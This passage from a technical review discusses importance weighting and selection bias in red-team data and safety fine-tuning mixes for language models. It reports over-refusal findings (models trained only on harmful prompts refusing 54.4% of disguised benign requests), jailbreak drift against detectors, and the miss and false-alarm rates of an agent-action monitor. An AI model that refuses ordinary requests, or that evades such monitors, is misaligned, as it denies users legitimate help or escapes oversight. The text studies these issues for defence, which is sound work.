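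A small L2 penalty on moving the parameters away from their starting values does not change this much. If the training loss still ends up below $\epsilon$, the predictions of a very wide network can differ from those of unweighted, unpenalised training only by an amount of order $\sqrt\epsilon$. The importance weights can have a substantial effect only if the penalty is strong enough to make the model fit its training data noticeably worse.

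With cross-entropy and no penalty, the result covers only linear models, because a neural network's parameters would grow without limit and the linear approximation used in the proof would fail. But Zhai and colleagues prove that a wide network with a small penalty classifies inputs the same way as a maximum-margin model that ignores the importance weights, except close to the decision boundary.

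### Changing the loss

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, argue that the exponential shape of the loss is to blame, not the size of the network. They propose a loss that falls more slowly at large margins. In its simplest form it equals $1/m$ for margins above 1, and a weight then gives

$$\frac{w}{m}=\frac{1}{m/w}.$$

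The weight divides the margin instead of subtracting from it, so it still matters when margins are large. In the two-example classifier, the attack's margin ends up $\sqrt[3]{100}$, or about 4.6, times the harmless request's (the match with $\log 100$ is a coincidence), and the boundary settles near −0.65.

Because of the cube root, the usual weights are also too small for this loss. If one class is $\tau$ times as common as the other in training but the two are equally common in use, the usual weight on the rare class is $\tau$. Wang and colleagues prove that a linear model achieves good accuracy with a weight of about $\tau^3$, which is 1,000 for a 10:1 imbalance.

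They tested the loss on two image tasks. The first was to tell cats from dogs, with ten times as many cats as dogs in the training data. The second was to tell blonde from dark hair, using 3,255 photographs of men and women. The smallest of the four combinations of sex and hair colour had 33 photographs. Both test sets were balanced. The table shows test accuracy in percent. "Larger weights" are the usual weights raised to the power of 1.5 for the animals and 2 for hair colour.

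| Training | Animals, cross-entropy | Animals, new loss | Hair, cross-entropy | Hair, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights, trained to the end | 60.5 | 56.4 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| Usual weights, trained to the end | 57.8 | 60.4 | 79.3 | 80.7 |
| Larger weights, trained to the end | 57.4 | 63.0 | 78.7 | 82.7 |
| Usual weights, stopped early | 62.5 | 63.4 | 84.9 | 84.0 |
| Larger weights, stopped early | 61.2 | 63.5 | 85.1 | 85.9 |

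When training ran to the end, weights improved results with the new loss but not with cross-entropy. But cross-entropy with the usual weights and early stopping did about as well as the best fully trained model on the animal task, and better on the hair-colour task. A developer who already stops early therefore has little to gain from changing the loss.

Discarding data sometimes worked even better for the group the model handled worst. On the hair task, accuracy for that group was 43.1% with weighted cross-entropy, 53.3% with a tuned version of the new loss, and 72.1% after cutting every group to the same size. Cutting the groups would leave only about 132 photographs, and the 72.1% figure has a standard error of 8.6 points. On the animal task, discarding cats did not help.

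The exponential tail cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhai and colleagues' first theorem uses squared loss, which has no such tail. Squared loss reaches its minimum when the model fits every label exactly, whatever the weights are. Wang and colleagues' loss never reaches a minimum, and the weights determine how fast each margin grows relative to the others.

A correction that does work brings back the trade-off between groups. *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error for "importance-weighted" estimators* (Lai and Muthukumar, 2024) studies a related method that requires larger margins on rare examples instead of multiplying their loss. In the paper's linear model, a larger adjustment raises accuracy for the worst-performing group but lowers average accuracy. If the adjustment is too large, the common group becomes the worst-performing one.

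### When correction helps a flexible model, and when it hurts

A flexible model does not always fit every example. The kernel ridge regression that Gogolashvili and colleagues studied, for example, has a penalty that normally stops it from memorising noise. In one simulation, the training inputs were centred on 0 and the test inputs on 1.5. Unweighted training did slightly better when the true function was smooth, but weighting helped when the function was almost a step. With polynomial models, weighting clearly helped when the model was a straight line.

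The step function is the more relevant case for safety policies with sharp boundaries. The model in that simulation used a Gaussian kernel, which can approximate a step more closely as the data grow, so by the paper's theory the advantage of weighting should eventually disappear. Weighting helped in the simulation because the data were limited and the penalty kept the curve smooth, so the model still made errors that weighting could trade off against each other.

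Importance weights can also make a network worse, as they did in Farquhar and colleagues' active learning experiments. One of their networks had about 80,000 parameters and classified handwritten digits. The harm was surprising because the weighted estimate of the loss was unbiased and no noisier than the unweighted one.

The proposed explanation is that two biases were cancelling out. Overfitting makes a model's loss lower on its training data than on new data, while active learning raises the training loss by picking difficult examples. The two effects were of similar size for the digits, so removing the active learning bias left the overfitting bias with little to offset it. Linear regression hardly overfitted, so removing the active learning bias clearly helped. For pictures of clothing, the overfitting bias was much larger than the active learning bias.

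The measurements fit this account but do not prove it. Training depends on how the estimated loss differs between models, so two errors can cancel in the overall level of the loss without producing a better model. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that selecting hard examples accidentally regularises the model, which is plausible, but they did not test it separately. They advise correcting the training loss when overfitting is unlikely. None of these problems arise in evaluation, because the model is already fixed.

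### Does this apply to safety fine-tuning?

The proofs describe training that continues until the model fits all its training data, but safety fine-tuning often stops after a few passes. Byrd and Lipton's one language experiment suggests that this difference matters. They fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases, a task for which developers usually stop after three or four passes. With the more extreme importance weights, the share of sentence pairs that BERT labelled as paraphrases took more than 100 passes to settle. If a developer had stopped at the usual point, the model's predictions would still have depended on the importance weights.

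Training data is also harder to fit with a language model than with a classifier, because a prompt can have many good replies. A model cannot give all of them a probability near 1, and it can fit the particular reply in the training set perfectly only by memorising it. Xu and colleagues prove that when a linear classifier cannot separate some of the data, training converges on that part to a unique solution determined by the weights. The theorem does not cover language models, but by analogy, weights should continue to matter in fine-tuning that leaves a substantial training loss.

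The weights' effect could still fade for part of the response. Many refusals start with nearly the same words, and a model may learn within one pass when to produce them. Its margins on those first words could then become large while the rest of the reply remains hard to predict. The weights might then have little influence on whether the model refuses, which is what the developer most wants to control, and more on how it words the answer. Nobody seems to have measured this.

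Recent experiments show that weights used for other purposes can change the result of fine-tuning. *PriFT* (2026) weights individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a model predicts. For every weighting rule tested, weights calculated from the original pretrained model worked better than weights calculated from the model being tuned, so the weights did affect the result. *DataFlex* (2026) cites work in which giving more weight to examples with a high loss improved training speed and final performance. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues for reducing the weight of queries that the model has already mastered.

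All these rules weight an input by how difficult it is for the model, whereas importance weights depend on how common the input is in traffic. The two can conflict, since an ordinary request that the model already answers well would get a low weight under these rules but possibly a high importance weight.

Weights can also have too much effect. *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* (2025) estimates them with classifiers and warns that they can grow without limit when a classifier is nearly certain, which makes training unstable. In a short training run, a few very large weights are probably a greater danger than weights losing their effect.

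### Weighting or resampling?

A developer can also change the balance by drawing some kinds of example more often instead of giving them more weight. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, prove that the two methods are equivalent if every training step uses the whole dataset. In practice each step uses a small batch, and the methods differ in how much the updates vary from step to step.

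Suppose 100 of 10,000 examples are attacks, and the developer wants attacks to carry half the total weight. Each attack needs a weight of 99. With random batches of 32, about 72% of batches contain no attacks, and attacks dominate most of the others. Drawing attacks half the time instead puts about 16 in each batch, which makes the training steps much steadier. But over 10,000 draws, the model sees each attack about 50 times instead of once, and may memorise it. For multilingual training, Li and colleagues recommend drawing rare languages very often at first and less often later. The same schedule might suit rare attacks, but that is also an inference.

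Changing the proportions of different sources affects language models. *Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models* (2026) adjusted the mixture of training text to make a small model resemble a chosen target model, and the result was closer to the target than a model trained on the original mixture. But the best proportions may depend on the model. In *Online Language Adaptive Sampling for Better Distributed Cross-lingual Gains* (2026), two quite different sampling rules favoured roughly the same five languages for any one model, but these languages differed between Gemma 2 9B and the older XLM-R.

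A data mixture can improve one measure and worsen another. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) chose proportions based on how well the trained model would predict held-out text. For two large models, these proportions gave the lowest average perplexity, a measure of prediction error. Results on other tests, including one of safety, did not reliably improve, and with Llama 3.1 8B, equal weighting did better on average. The paper attributes this to differences between the held-out text and the tests, so the held-out set also needs to resemble the target distribution.

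None of these experiments weights safety examples by $p/q$, so a developer who plans to should test whether it works. The simplest test is to train one copy with the weights and one without, stop both at the usual point, and compare their refusals on attacks and on ordinary requests. If the two copies behave alike and the training loss is close to zero, the developer should change the examples in the set instead of raising the weights. Weights are still useful for deciding when to stop training. Wang and colleagues chose the stopping point by weighted accuracy on held-out examples, which works even when the weights in the training loss have no effect, because the model never trains on those examples.

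## Which selection biases can weighting not remove?

Even when importance weights do change a model, they correct only for the differences between red-team data and traffic that the developer has recorded. Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, worked out when the correction is valid. Let $s$ be 1 if an example enters the dataset and 0 if it does not, and let $y$ be its label, such as whether the model's response was harmful. Weighting by the inputs $x$ needs

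$$P(s=1\mid x,y)=P(s=1\mid x)>0$$

for every $x$ that users send. In other words, selection depends only on recorded inputs, and every input has some chance of selection. The correct weight is then $P(s=1)/P(s=1\mid x)$, which is the density ratio $p/q$ in another form.

Zadrozny tested weighting on records of charity donations. A program selected lower-income donors with a probability of 0.3 and higher-income donors with a probability of 0.9. Richer donors gave more, so the average donation in the selected samples was consistently too high. Weighting by income brought the estimates back to the true average of 15.62, with slightly more variance. Weighting worked because selection depended only on income, which was in the records.

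Zadrozny argues that correcting an evaluation is more important than correcting training. Some methods, such as logistic regression, can learn the right answer from a skewed sample if the sample is large enough. The straight-line example shows that the model must also be well specified. An average failure rate, however, always depends on the mix of inputs.

### Inputs that could never be selected

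A red team that works only in English never writes a prompt in Swahili, and a weight can't increase the influence of an example that doesn't exist. Farquhar and colleagues give a formula for the bias that remains. Let $r$ be the true average loss, $N$ the size of the pool and $I$ the set of messages that the selection rule always ignores. Both of their weighted estimators, PURE and LURE, then have the average

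$$\mathbb{E}[\hat R]=r-\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1N\sum_{n\in I}\ell_n\right].$$

The estimate counts every ignored message as a success. Suppose 80% of a pool is in English, and the model fails on 1% of the English messages and 5% of the rest. The true failure rate is 1.8%, but if a team samples only the English messages, its estimate averages 0.8%. Self-normalising the weights raises this to 1%, which assumes the model fails as often in other languages as in English.

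If the developer recorded the selection probabilities, they can check for gaps by averaging the weights. The average should be about 1, but in this example it is about 0.8, the share of the pool that the team could reach. For prompts written by hand, a developer can take a few hundred random traffic messages and look for the most similar red-team prompt to each. Messages with no close match show what the red-team prompts don't cover. Neither check can find inputs missing from the pool itself, such as messages that a privacy filter removed.

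With free text, almost every message is unique, so the red-team set and the traffic may have hardly any exact inputs in common. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows how large the resulting errors can be. In one example, training and target inputs alternate along a line, like odd and even house numbers on a street. The training inputs are the odd numbers, all labelled 0, and the target inputs are the even numbers, all labelled 1. Covariate shift holds because no input appears in both sets with different labels. The two sets also look almost identical to a test that compares how many points fall in each stretch of the line. Yet with six numbers in each set, a classifier with a single cut-off that gets every odd number right gets at least five of the six even numbers wrong. Giving the missing points a tiny probability of selection would satisfy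 Zadrozny's condition without solving the practical problem.

They also prove that no other method can avoid this in general. However many labelled examples a learner has from the training source and unlabelled examples from the target, there are cases in which it has at least a 50% chance of being wrong on half or more of the target inputs, even if covariate shift holds and the two input distributions are close. The same is true if covariate shift holds and some available model is accurate on both sources. Learning is possible if the distributions are close and such a model exists, but then the covariate shift assumption adds nothing.

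These are worst cases. In practice, similar messages usually deserve similar responses, so weighting by broad features is reasonable. This assumption is weakest near the sharp boundaries of a safety policy. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* finds that even under much stronger assumptions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, though, most of those examples can be unlabelled messages from the target, which are much cheaper than labelled ones.

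### Keeping only successful attacks

Suppose a red team hands over only its 200 successful attacks. The model failed on every one, so its failure rate is 100% under any weighting. The 200 attacks could look the same whether the team made 400 attempts, for a success rate of 50%, or 20,000, for a success rate of 1%. Whether an attack was saved depended on its outcome, which breaks Zadrozny's condition. Keeping only successes also produced the fooling questions that trained worse models than random attempts did.

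Selection on the outcome can also hide what causes it. Winship and Mare (1992), in *Models for Sample Selection Bias*, describe using a sample of people who earn less than $15,000 to estimate how education affects income. Highly educated people enter the sample only if they earn unusually little for their education, so education seems to matter less than it does. Similarly, if testers report only the most severe responses, a developer who studies those reports may underestimate how much the causes contribute to severity.

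A dataset that includes unsuccessful attacks can still mislead if nobody recorded how many tries were behind each result. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 supposedly harmful prompts, undisguised, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model. When they collected 50 responses per prompt at a setting that makes responses highly random, 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. An earlier study that collected one response per prompt reported 31% for the same prompts and model, although it used a different judge. Nobody can recover the success rate of a single try from a log that contains only the best response to each prompt.

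A red-team file shows signs of this bias if nearly every attack in it succeeds or if it has no column for the number of tries. Saving unsuccessful attempts too, or a known share of them, solves the problem. Suppose the team saves every success and a random tenth of the other attempts, and has 20 successes and 98 others. Weighting the others by 10 gives an estimated success rate of $20/(20+980)=2\%$. This works even though selection depended on the outcome, because the team knows the probability of keeping each kind of attempt and neither probability is zero. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that without very detailed logs, such problems are often impossible to correct afterwards.

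### A trait nobody recorded

Red teams recruit people who are good at breaking models. Suppose experts and other people write about the same mix of topics and send equal numbers of messages, but experts make the model fail much more often.

| Group | Share of red-teamers | Share of users | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 90% | 1% | 30% |
| Everyone else | 10% | 99% | 1% |

The developer records the topic of each message but not who wrote it. Since the topics match, every importance weight is 1, and weighting leaves the red-team average unchanged:

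$$0.9\times30\%+0.1\times1\%=27.1\%.$$

The true failure rate among users is

$$0.01\times30\%+0.99\times1\%=1.29\%.$$

The estimate is 21 times too high, and collecting more red-team data would only make the developer more confident in it. The red-team estimate would instead be too low if the testers were contractors working through a list of standard prompts and a few users were far more skilled.

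If the developer had recorded expertise, the weights would be $0.01/0.9\approx0.011$ for experts and $0.99/0.1=9.9$ for everyone else, and the estimate would average 1.29%. But 1,000 messages would have an effective sample size of only about 102, because the 100 from non-experts would carry 99% of the weight.

In this example, expertise affects the model only through what experts write, so weighting by the full text of each message would correct for it, if that were practical. If the weights use only broad features such as topic, any trait that those features miss and that affects both selection and failure causes the same problem as a missing record. Some traits would matter even if the weights used the full text. For example, the right answer to a question about medicine doses may depend on whether the person asking is a child, which may not be clear from the message.

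A wide spread in failure rates among testers working on the same topic is a warning sign. A small random sample of traffic is a more direct test. If the true failure rate were 27.1%, the chance of 20 random messages all getting acceptable responses would be about 0.2%. If it were 1.29%, the chance would be about 77%. Twenty labels are too few to estimate the true rate, but they will probably be enough to rule out whichever of these two rates is wrong.

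### Heckman's two-step correction

Economists have studied unrecorded traits for decades. For example, when they examined what determines women's wages, they could observe wages only for women with jobs, and the pay a woman could expect affected whether she took a job. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, treats the bias as a missing variable that the analyst can estimate and include in the analysis.

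The first step uses everyone, employed or not, to estimate how recorded characteristics $z$ affect selection. It assumes that a person enters the sample if $z\cdot\delta+v$ is above zero, where $\delta$ is a set of coefficients and $v$ stands for everything unrecorded and follows a standard normal distribution. The second step fits the outcome using only the people in the sample, but adds a term to the regression:

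$$\mathbb{E}[y\mid x,\,s=1]=x\cdot\beta+\gamma\,\frac{\phi(z\cdot\delta)}{\Phi(z\cdot\delta)}.$$

Here $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution function, and $\gamma$ is the covariance between $v$ and the unrecorded causes of the outcome. The fraction is the average of $v$ among people in the sample with characteristics $z$. It is about 0.8 for people who had a 50% chance of selection and 2.7 for those who had a 1% chance, because someone selected despite a low chance probably had a strong unrecorded reason for being selected. In a red team, that reason might be expertise.

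The method requires records of the people or prompts that did not enter the sample. A company that recruits testers from its own users might have these records, but a red team has no list of the prompts it didn't think to write.

It also usually requires a variable that affects selection but not the outcome. Without one, $x$ and $z$ are the same, and the analyst can separate the two terms only because the fraction is nonlinear. Winship and Mare warn that the estimates can then be very imprecise. A developer could create such a variable by offering a higher fee to a random half of the potential testers, as long as the fee did not also make them try harder. Asking testers about their expertise would be simpler, but users would have to answer the same question.

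The standard correction also assumes a normal distribution, which is a particular problem when the sample is a small part of the population. Winship and Mare cite a study of a simpler model that estimated only an average. When the normal assumption was wrong, the bias was minimal if the sample contained 75% of cases but substantial in almost every setting if it contained less than half. Red-team prompts are a tiny fraction of the prompts people could send. The usual versions of the correction for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a response is harmful, also assume normal distributions.

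Even where the data were more suitable, Heckman's method gave mixed results. Researchers used variants of it to estimate the effects of job training, then compared their estimates with those from randomised experiments. The estimates were closer to the experimental results than those from ordinary regression, but they often still differed substantially and changed depending on which variables were used in the selection step.

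### Labels that follow different rules

Red-team labelers may mark any advice on drug doses as harmful, even though the policy after release allows the model to give nurses this advice. Weighting changes how much each example counts but not its label, so the model still learns the red team's rule.

Ben-David and colleagues give a pair of examples that can be restated in terms of a message filter. Suppose the filter scores messages from 0 to 1 by how technical they are, and can only allow everything below a cut-off and block everything above it. The red-team messages are spread evenly over this range. Their labels are "allow" below 0.7, "block" from 0.7 to 0.9, and "allow" above 0.9, where most questions come from professionals. The product is for specialists, so its users send only messages above 0.9.

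Unweighted training puts the cut-off at 0.7, which is wrong for only 10% of the red-team messages but blocks everything users send. Weighted training uses only the messages above 0.9 and learns to allow them all. If the red team's labels match the production policy, the weighted filter is always right in use and the unweighted one is always wrong. If the production policy is to block these messages, the reverse is true. The labelled red-team data and the unlabelled traffic are the same in both cases, so the developer can't tell from them which filter to use.

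An automatic judge can cause a similar problem even when the policy stays the same. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both fail on 50% of attacks, and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The measured failure rates can still be 46% for one system and 60% for the other. This happens if the judge catches 76% of harmful responses from the first system and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% for the second. The same could happen with one model if the judge makes different mistakes on attacks and on ordinary messages. If the developer knows both error rates for each source, the true failure rate is

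$$\frac{\text{measured rate}-\text{false positive rate}}{\text{true positive rate}-\text{false positive rate}}.$$

For the second system this gives $(0.60-0.30)/(0.90-0.30)=0.50$, as it should.

To detect either problem, a developer can mix a few hundred red-team and production examples, hide where each came from, and have both groups of labelers label all of them. If the groups disagree, they are following different rules. If they agree with each other but not with the original labels, knowing the source may have influenced the original labels. Careful human labels for the same examples would also show the judge's error rates on each source.

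### A target that moves

Weights calculated from June's traffic don't account for changes in what users send in July. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of change using 3,900 jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

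Retraining the detector every week on its own predictions reduced the overall miss rate from 4% to 0.3%, with the detectors set to flag 0.1% of harmless requests. This required no human labels after the first month. It worked because jailbreaks changed gradually, so the detector could recognise most of the new ones before they drifted too far from the old ones. Retraining can't be relied on to catch entirely new kinds of attack, so Piet and colleagues built a separate monitor that combines a suspicious prompt with other requests known to be harmful and checks whether the model answers them.

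The study probably understates the problem, because it assumes that attackers do not adapt to the detector. In practice, users and attackers react to the model. If a new version refuses a certain wording, people who want the answer will try another. The target distribution then depends on the model's parameters. Weights calculated from earlier traffic cannot correct for this, because a developer would have to predict how people will respond to a model before releasing it.

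A developer can check whether inputs have changed by training a classifier to tell last month's traffic from this month's. If the classifier does better than chance on messages left out of its training, the traffic has changed and the weights are out of date. This test doesn't measure whether the model has become less safe. For that, the developer needs labels for a small random sample of recent traffic.

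### A badly estimated density ratio

All the earlier problems can occur even if the developer knows the density ratio exactly. In practice the ratio is often an estimate, $\hat w$, which causes an additional error in the average loss of

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[(\hat w(x)-w(x))\,\ell(x)\big],$$

where $w$ is the true ratio. Mistakes in the weights therefore do most damage on inputs where the model often fails. Take the earlier set that was half attacks, where the model failed only on attacks and the true failure rate in traffic was 0.1%. If the developer's classifier puts attacks at 3% of traffic instead of 1%, the estimate triples to 0.3%. The weights are then 0.06 and 1.94, which still average 1, so the check for missing inputs would not detect this error.

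A better check is to compare the weighted red-team set with traffic on features the developer did not use to build the weights, such as message length, language or the share of messages containing code. If 8% of traffic contains code but code accounts for 20% of the red-team set's total weight, the weights are wrong. Passing the check is weaker evidence that the weights are right, since Kimura and Hino note that matching a finite number of averages does not guarantee the true ratio. They also cite experiments in which several weighted estimates consistently understated a model's error.

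Very unequal weights add noise even when they are exact. In *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*, Liu and Ziebart (2014) therefore propose training a classifier to do well in the worst case instead of using weights.

### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

A developer who cannot remove a bias can still estimate how large an error it might cause. Winship and Mare describe an approach by the economist Charles Manski that makes no assumptions about the missing cases. In the English-only example, the red team can cover 80% of messages, and the model fails on 1% of those. It could fail on anywhere from none to all of the other 20%, so the overall failure rate must be between 0.8% and 20.8%.

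That range includes the true rate of 1.8% but is probably too wide to be useful. The developer can narrow it to between 1% and 2.8% by assuming that the model fails at least as often in other languages as in English, but no more than ten times as often. Labelling some messages in other languages would be better than relying on either range.

Sensitivity analysis works in a similar way for unrecorded traits. *Learning from a Biased Sample* (2022) allows recorded inputs to affect selection in any way, but limits the effect of everything else to a factor $\Gamma$. Among examples with the same recorded inputs, none can have a chance of selection more than $\Gamma$ times the average or less than $1/\Gamma$ of it. Setting $\Gamma=1$ gives Zadrozny's condition. If the observed failure rate for some input is $f$, the true rate $t$ must satisfy

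$$\max\!\left(\frac f\Gamma,\;1-\Gamma(1-f)\right)\le t\le\min\!\left(\Gamma f,\;1-\frac{1-f}{\Gamma}\right).$$

A developer can also train a model to minimise its worst-case error within these limits. In one of the paper's examples, an outcome in the selected data is 10 two-thirds of the time and −10 the rest of the time. Ordinary least squares predicts the average, about 3.3. Worst-case training predicts 2 if $\Gamma$ is 1.2. It predicts 0 if $\Gamma$ is 1.5 or more, because the data then no longer show whether the true average is positive or negative. *Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection* (2023) uses the same model of selection to choose treatments that work well in the worst case.

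$\Gamma$ is hard to choose because it can't be estimated from the selected data. In the expert example, where the estimate was 27.1%, a seemingly cautious value of 2 gives a range of 13.6% to 54.2%, far above the true rate of 1.29%. The range includes the true rate only if $\Gamma$ is at least 21. Instead of choosing a value, a developer can calculate how large $\Gamma$ would have to be to change a decision. If the limit for release is a failure rate of 2%, the model could meet it only if $\Gamma$ is at least 13.6. A bias that strong would be implausible in many surveys, but in this example experts are 90 times as common in the red team as among users.

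## Which mix of attack, plainly harmful and benign prompts works in safety fine-tuning?

A red team's choices also affect what a model learns from the team's data. A safety dataset containing only attacks doesn't show the model how to answer harmless requests, so developers usually add benign prompts that resemble the harmful ones.

### Why harmful prompts alone teach a shortcut

If every prompt in the set is a threat with a violent verb, refusing every prompt that contains a violent verb fits the data as well as recognising threats does, and is probably easier to learn.

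Harmless requests with the same verbs make the shortcut costly. If they make up a share $b$ of the prompts with violent verbs, a model that notices only the verb can do no better than refuse with probability $1-b$. Its average loss on the decision to refuse is then

$$H(b)=-b\log b-(1-b)\log(1-b).$$

If a model decides whether to refuse only by checking for violent verbs, its lowest possible average loss on prompts with those verbs is zero when none are harmless, about 0.20 when 5% are, and 0.69 when half are. The model can reduce the loss further only by learning what separates the threats from the harmless questions, so it has the most to gain from an even split. Adding requests to shorten a cover letter doesn't help, because a model that refuses every prompt with a violent verb already answers them.

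### Four kinds of prompt

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, the first open safety dataset to combine four kinds of prompt. It has about 262,000 prompts with responses:

- 50,050 plain harmful requests
- 50,050 plain benign requests that resemble them, such as a question about eliminating bacteria from raw sushi
- 82,728 harmful requests in disguise
- 78,706 benign requests with the same kinds of disguise

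Language models wrote the prompts and the responses. The disguises came from real chat logs, where the researchers found 105,000 uses of jailbreak tactics. They kept only logged prompts that drew a harmful response from a lightly safety-trained model, so the collection leaves out attacks that model already resisted.

To test the mixture, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general instructions and 50,000 prompts of each kind. They trained other copies with some kinds left out. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each copy complied with and the percentage of benign ones it refused. The plain requests come from two public benchmarks, HarmBench and XSTest, and the disguised ones from held-out WildJailbreak prompts. The last column uses human-written jailbreaks from a separate collection, Do Anything Now.

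| Safety data | Complied: plain harmful | Complied: disguised harmful | Refused: plain benign | Refused: disguised benign | Complied: outside jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 8.4 | 0.8 | 66.0 |
| All four kinds | 3.1 | 1.7 | 8.8 | 1.6 | 14.0 |
| Harmful only | 5.7 | 0.2 | 10.0 | 54.4 | 36.7 |
| Plain only | 1.9 | 57.5 | 6.4 | 1.2 | 43.7 |
| Plain harmful only | 5.0 | 58.2 | 10.4 | 2.0 | 49.3 |
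| Disguised only | 20.8 | 2.5 | 6.8 | 2.8 | 16.0 |
| Disguised harmful only | 32.1 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 54.8 | 44.3 |

When trained without benign prompts, the model refused 136 of the 250 disguised benign requests, compared with four when it trained on all four kinds of data. It had evidently learned to treat the disguise as a reason to refuse. The refusal rates for plain benign requests, 8.8% and 10.0%, differed by only three of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts. This is probably because the general instructions already included many plain requests with helpful answers but few, if any, in the form of a jailbreak. Benign prompts therefore seem to help most when they share the form of the harmful ones.

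Training on benign prompts also made the model safer. Without them, compliance with the outside jailbreaks rose from 14.0% to 36.7%. The model may have learned to recognise WildJailbreak's disguises instead of harmful intent, which would make it easy to fool with a different disguise. The smaller amount of safety data may also have contributed. The model trained only on harmful prompts had the lowest compliance rate on WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests, 0.2%, so a developer who tested only on attacks like those in the training set would have chosen it.

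Adding 2,000 safety examples improved safety considerably, but the model needed up to 60,000, mixed with 150,000 general instructions, to handle more than 95% of harmful and benign test requests properly. General ability suffered little. With all four kinds of prompt, the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of everyday instructions, was 74.6%, compared with 75.9% without safety data, and the score on MT-Bench, a test of longer conversations, rose from 5.84 to 6.29. Those two tests are the closest to ordinary traffic. The disguised benign prompts are synthetic, so 54.4% is not an estimate of how often the model would refuse real users.

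### Benign twins

A benign twin is a harmless example that differs from a harmful one only in the detail that makes the latter harmful. *STEPSAFE* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used benign twins to train a monitor for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The monitor, a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3-4B, checks each action before the agent takes it and can let the agent continue, ask a question or stop it.

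GPT-5.6 wrote 512 unsafe runs and a harmless twin for each. The two runs in a pair are identical up to the violation, where they differ in one permission, recipient, action or fact about a source. For example, an agent might send a report to an authorised colleague in one run and to an outsider in the other. An alarm before that point would stop the harmless run too, so the monitor has to classify the action itself.

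Gu and colleagues chose informative data for the 512 pairs in two ways. They based 328 pairs on the monitor's mistakes, including false alarms, and 184 on kinds of violation that were scarce in existing data. For example, the share of violations involving an agent's stored memory grew 2.7-fold.

On five existing benchmarks, the finished monitor failed to stop 27.6% of unsafe runs in time, compared with 33.3% for Qwen3-4B before training. It interrupted 20.0% of safe runs, compared with 35.9%. Gu and colleagues report that adding the red-team pairs improved both rates. They added the unsafe runs and their twins together, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the twins.

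They also tested the monitor on 327 pairs of existing runs, each pairing a safe and an unsafe run of the same task. A monitor that relies only on the task's topic would flag both or neither. Before training, Qwen3-4B flagged both runs in 55.0% of pairs and classified both correctly in 36.4%. The finished monitor flagged both in 16.5% and classified both correctly in 75.5%.

Part of the improvement came from teaching the monitor why some actions are harmless. When Gu and colleagues added only explanations of violations, the share of safe runs the monitor left uninterrupted fell from 79.1% to 77.1%. When they also added rules drawn from its false alarms, the share rose to 80.0%. Explaining only violations apparently encourages false alarms, much as training only on harmful prompts encourages refusals.

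Unsafe runs are probably far more common in these benchmarks than in deployment. If one run in 1,000 were unsafe, in 100,000 runs a monitor with these error rates would stop about 72 of the 100 unsafe ones and interrupt nearly 20,000 safe ones. Ordinary runs are probably easier to recognise as safe than the benchmark's, so the monitor should interrupt fewer of them, but measuring how many fewer would require a test on ordinary runs.

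### Variety among the harmful prompts

Benign contrasts cannot make up for kinds of harm that are missing from the set. In *TRIDENT*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) generated harmful prompts that vary in wording, type of harm and method of disguising it. They fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had no safety training, using 3,000 examples either from their dataset or from one of six others.

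Across seven attack tests, the share of responses rated extremely harmful averaged 38% before fine-tuning. It fell to 7% after fine-tuning on the TRIDENT prompts and to 10% after fine-tuning on red-team prompts from WildJailbreak, the next-best dataset. One of the seven tests consisted of TRIDENT prompts, but TRIDENT still has the lowest average when that test is excluded. WildJailbreak did slightly better on two of the other six tests.

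Wu and colleagues then reduced one kind of variety at a time. With less varied wording, the average rate of extremely harmful responses was 19%, compared with 12% with the original wording. With a single family of disguises, the rate was 20% or 24%, depending on the family, compared with 10% for a mixture. One of the single-family sets left the model slightly worse on one test than with no safety training. When they used only two of the 14 kinds of harm, the model became slightly safer on those two and less safe on the others. These results match the question-answering experiments, where accuracy was lower when coverage was poor.

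The effect on ordinary requests is unclear. Wu and colleagues did not measure over-refusal. They used prompts from XSTest, a benchmark designed to detect it, as attacks, so refusing could only improve the score. They found at least 8% more top-rated answers on a helpfulness test, but the original model often gave irrelevant answers or repeated the question, so almost any training in conversation might have helped. All 3,000 training examples were harmful, as they were for the WildJailbreak copy that refused most disguised benign requests, and these tests would not reveal the same problem.

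The comparison also left out WildJailbreak's main advantage, because Wu and colleagues used only its red-team prompts and wrote new responses to them. Their results show which harmful prompts work best on their own, but a full mixture could rank differently.

### Choosing what the model lacks

Fine-tuning a model for a narrower task, such as mathematics, can weaken its refusals of harmful requests even if the task data is harmless. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by adding one safety example for every 100 task examples, or about 70 to 100 safety examples in total. They tested three models on seven tasks, from arithmetic to translation.

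Their selection method, also called DataRx, looks for safety examples that the model would currently get wrong. For each harmful request $x$, it compares the refusal in the dataset with the model's own reply:

$$s(x)=R(x,\,y_{\text{refusal}})-R(x,\,y_{\text{own}}).$$

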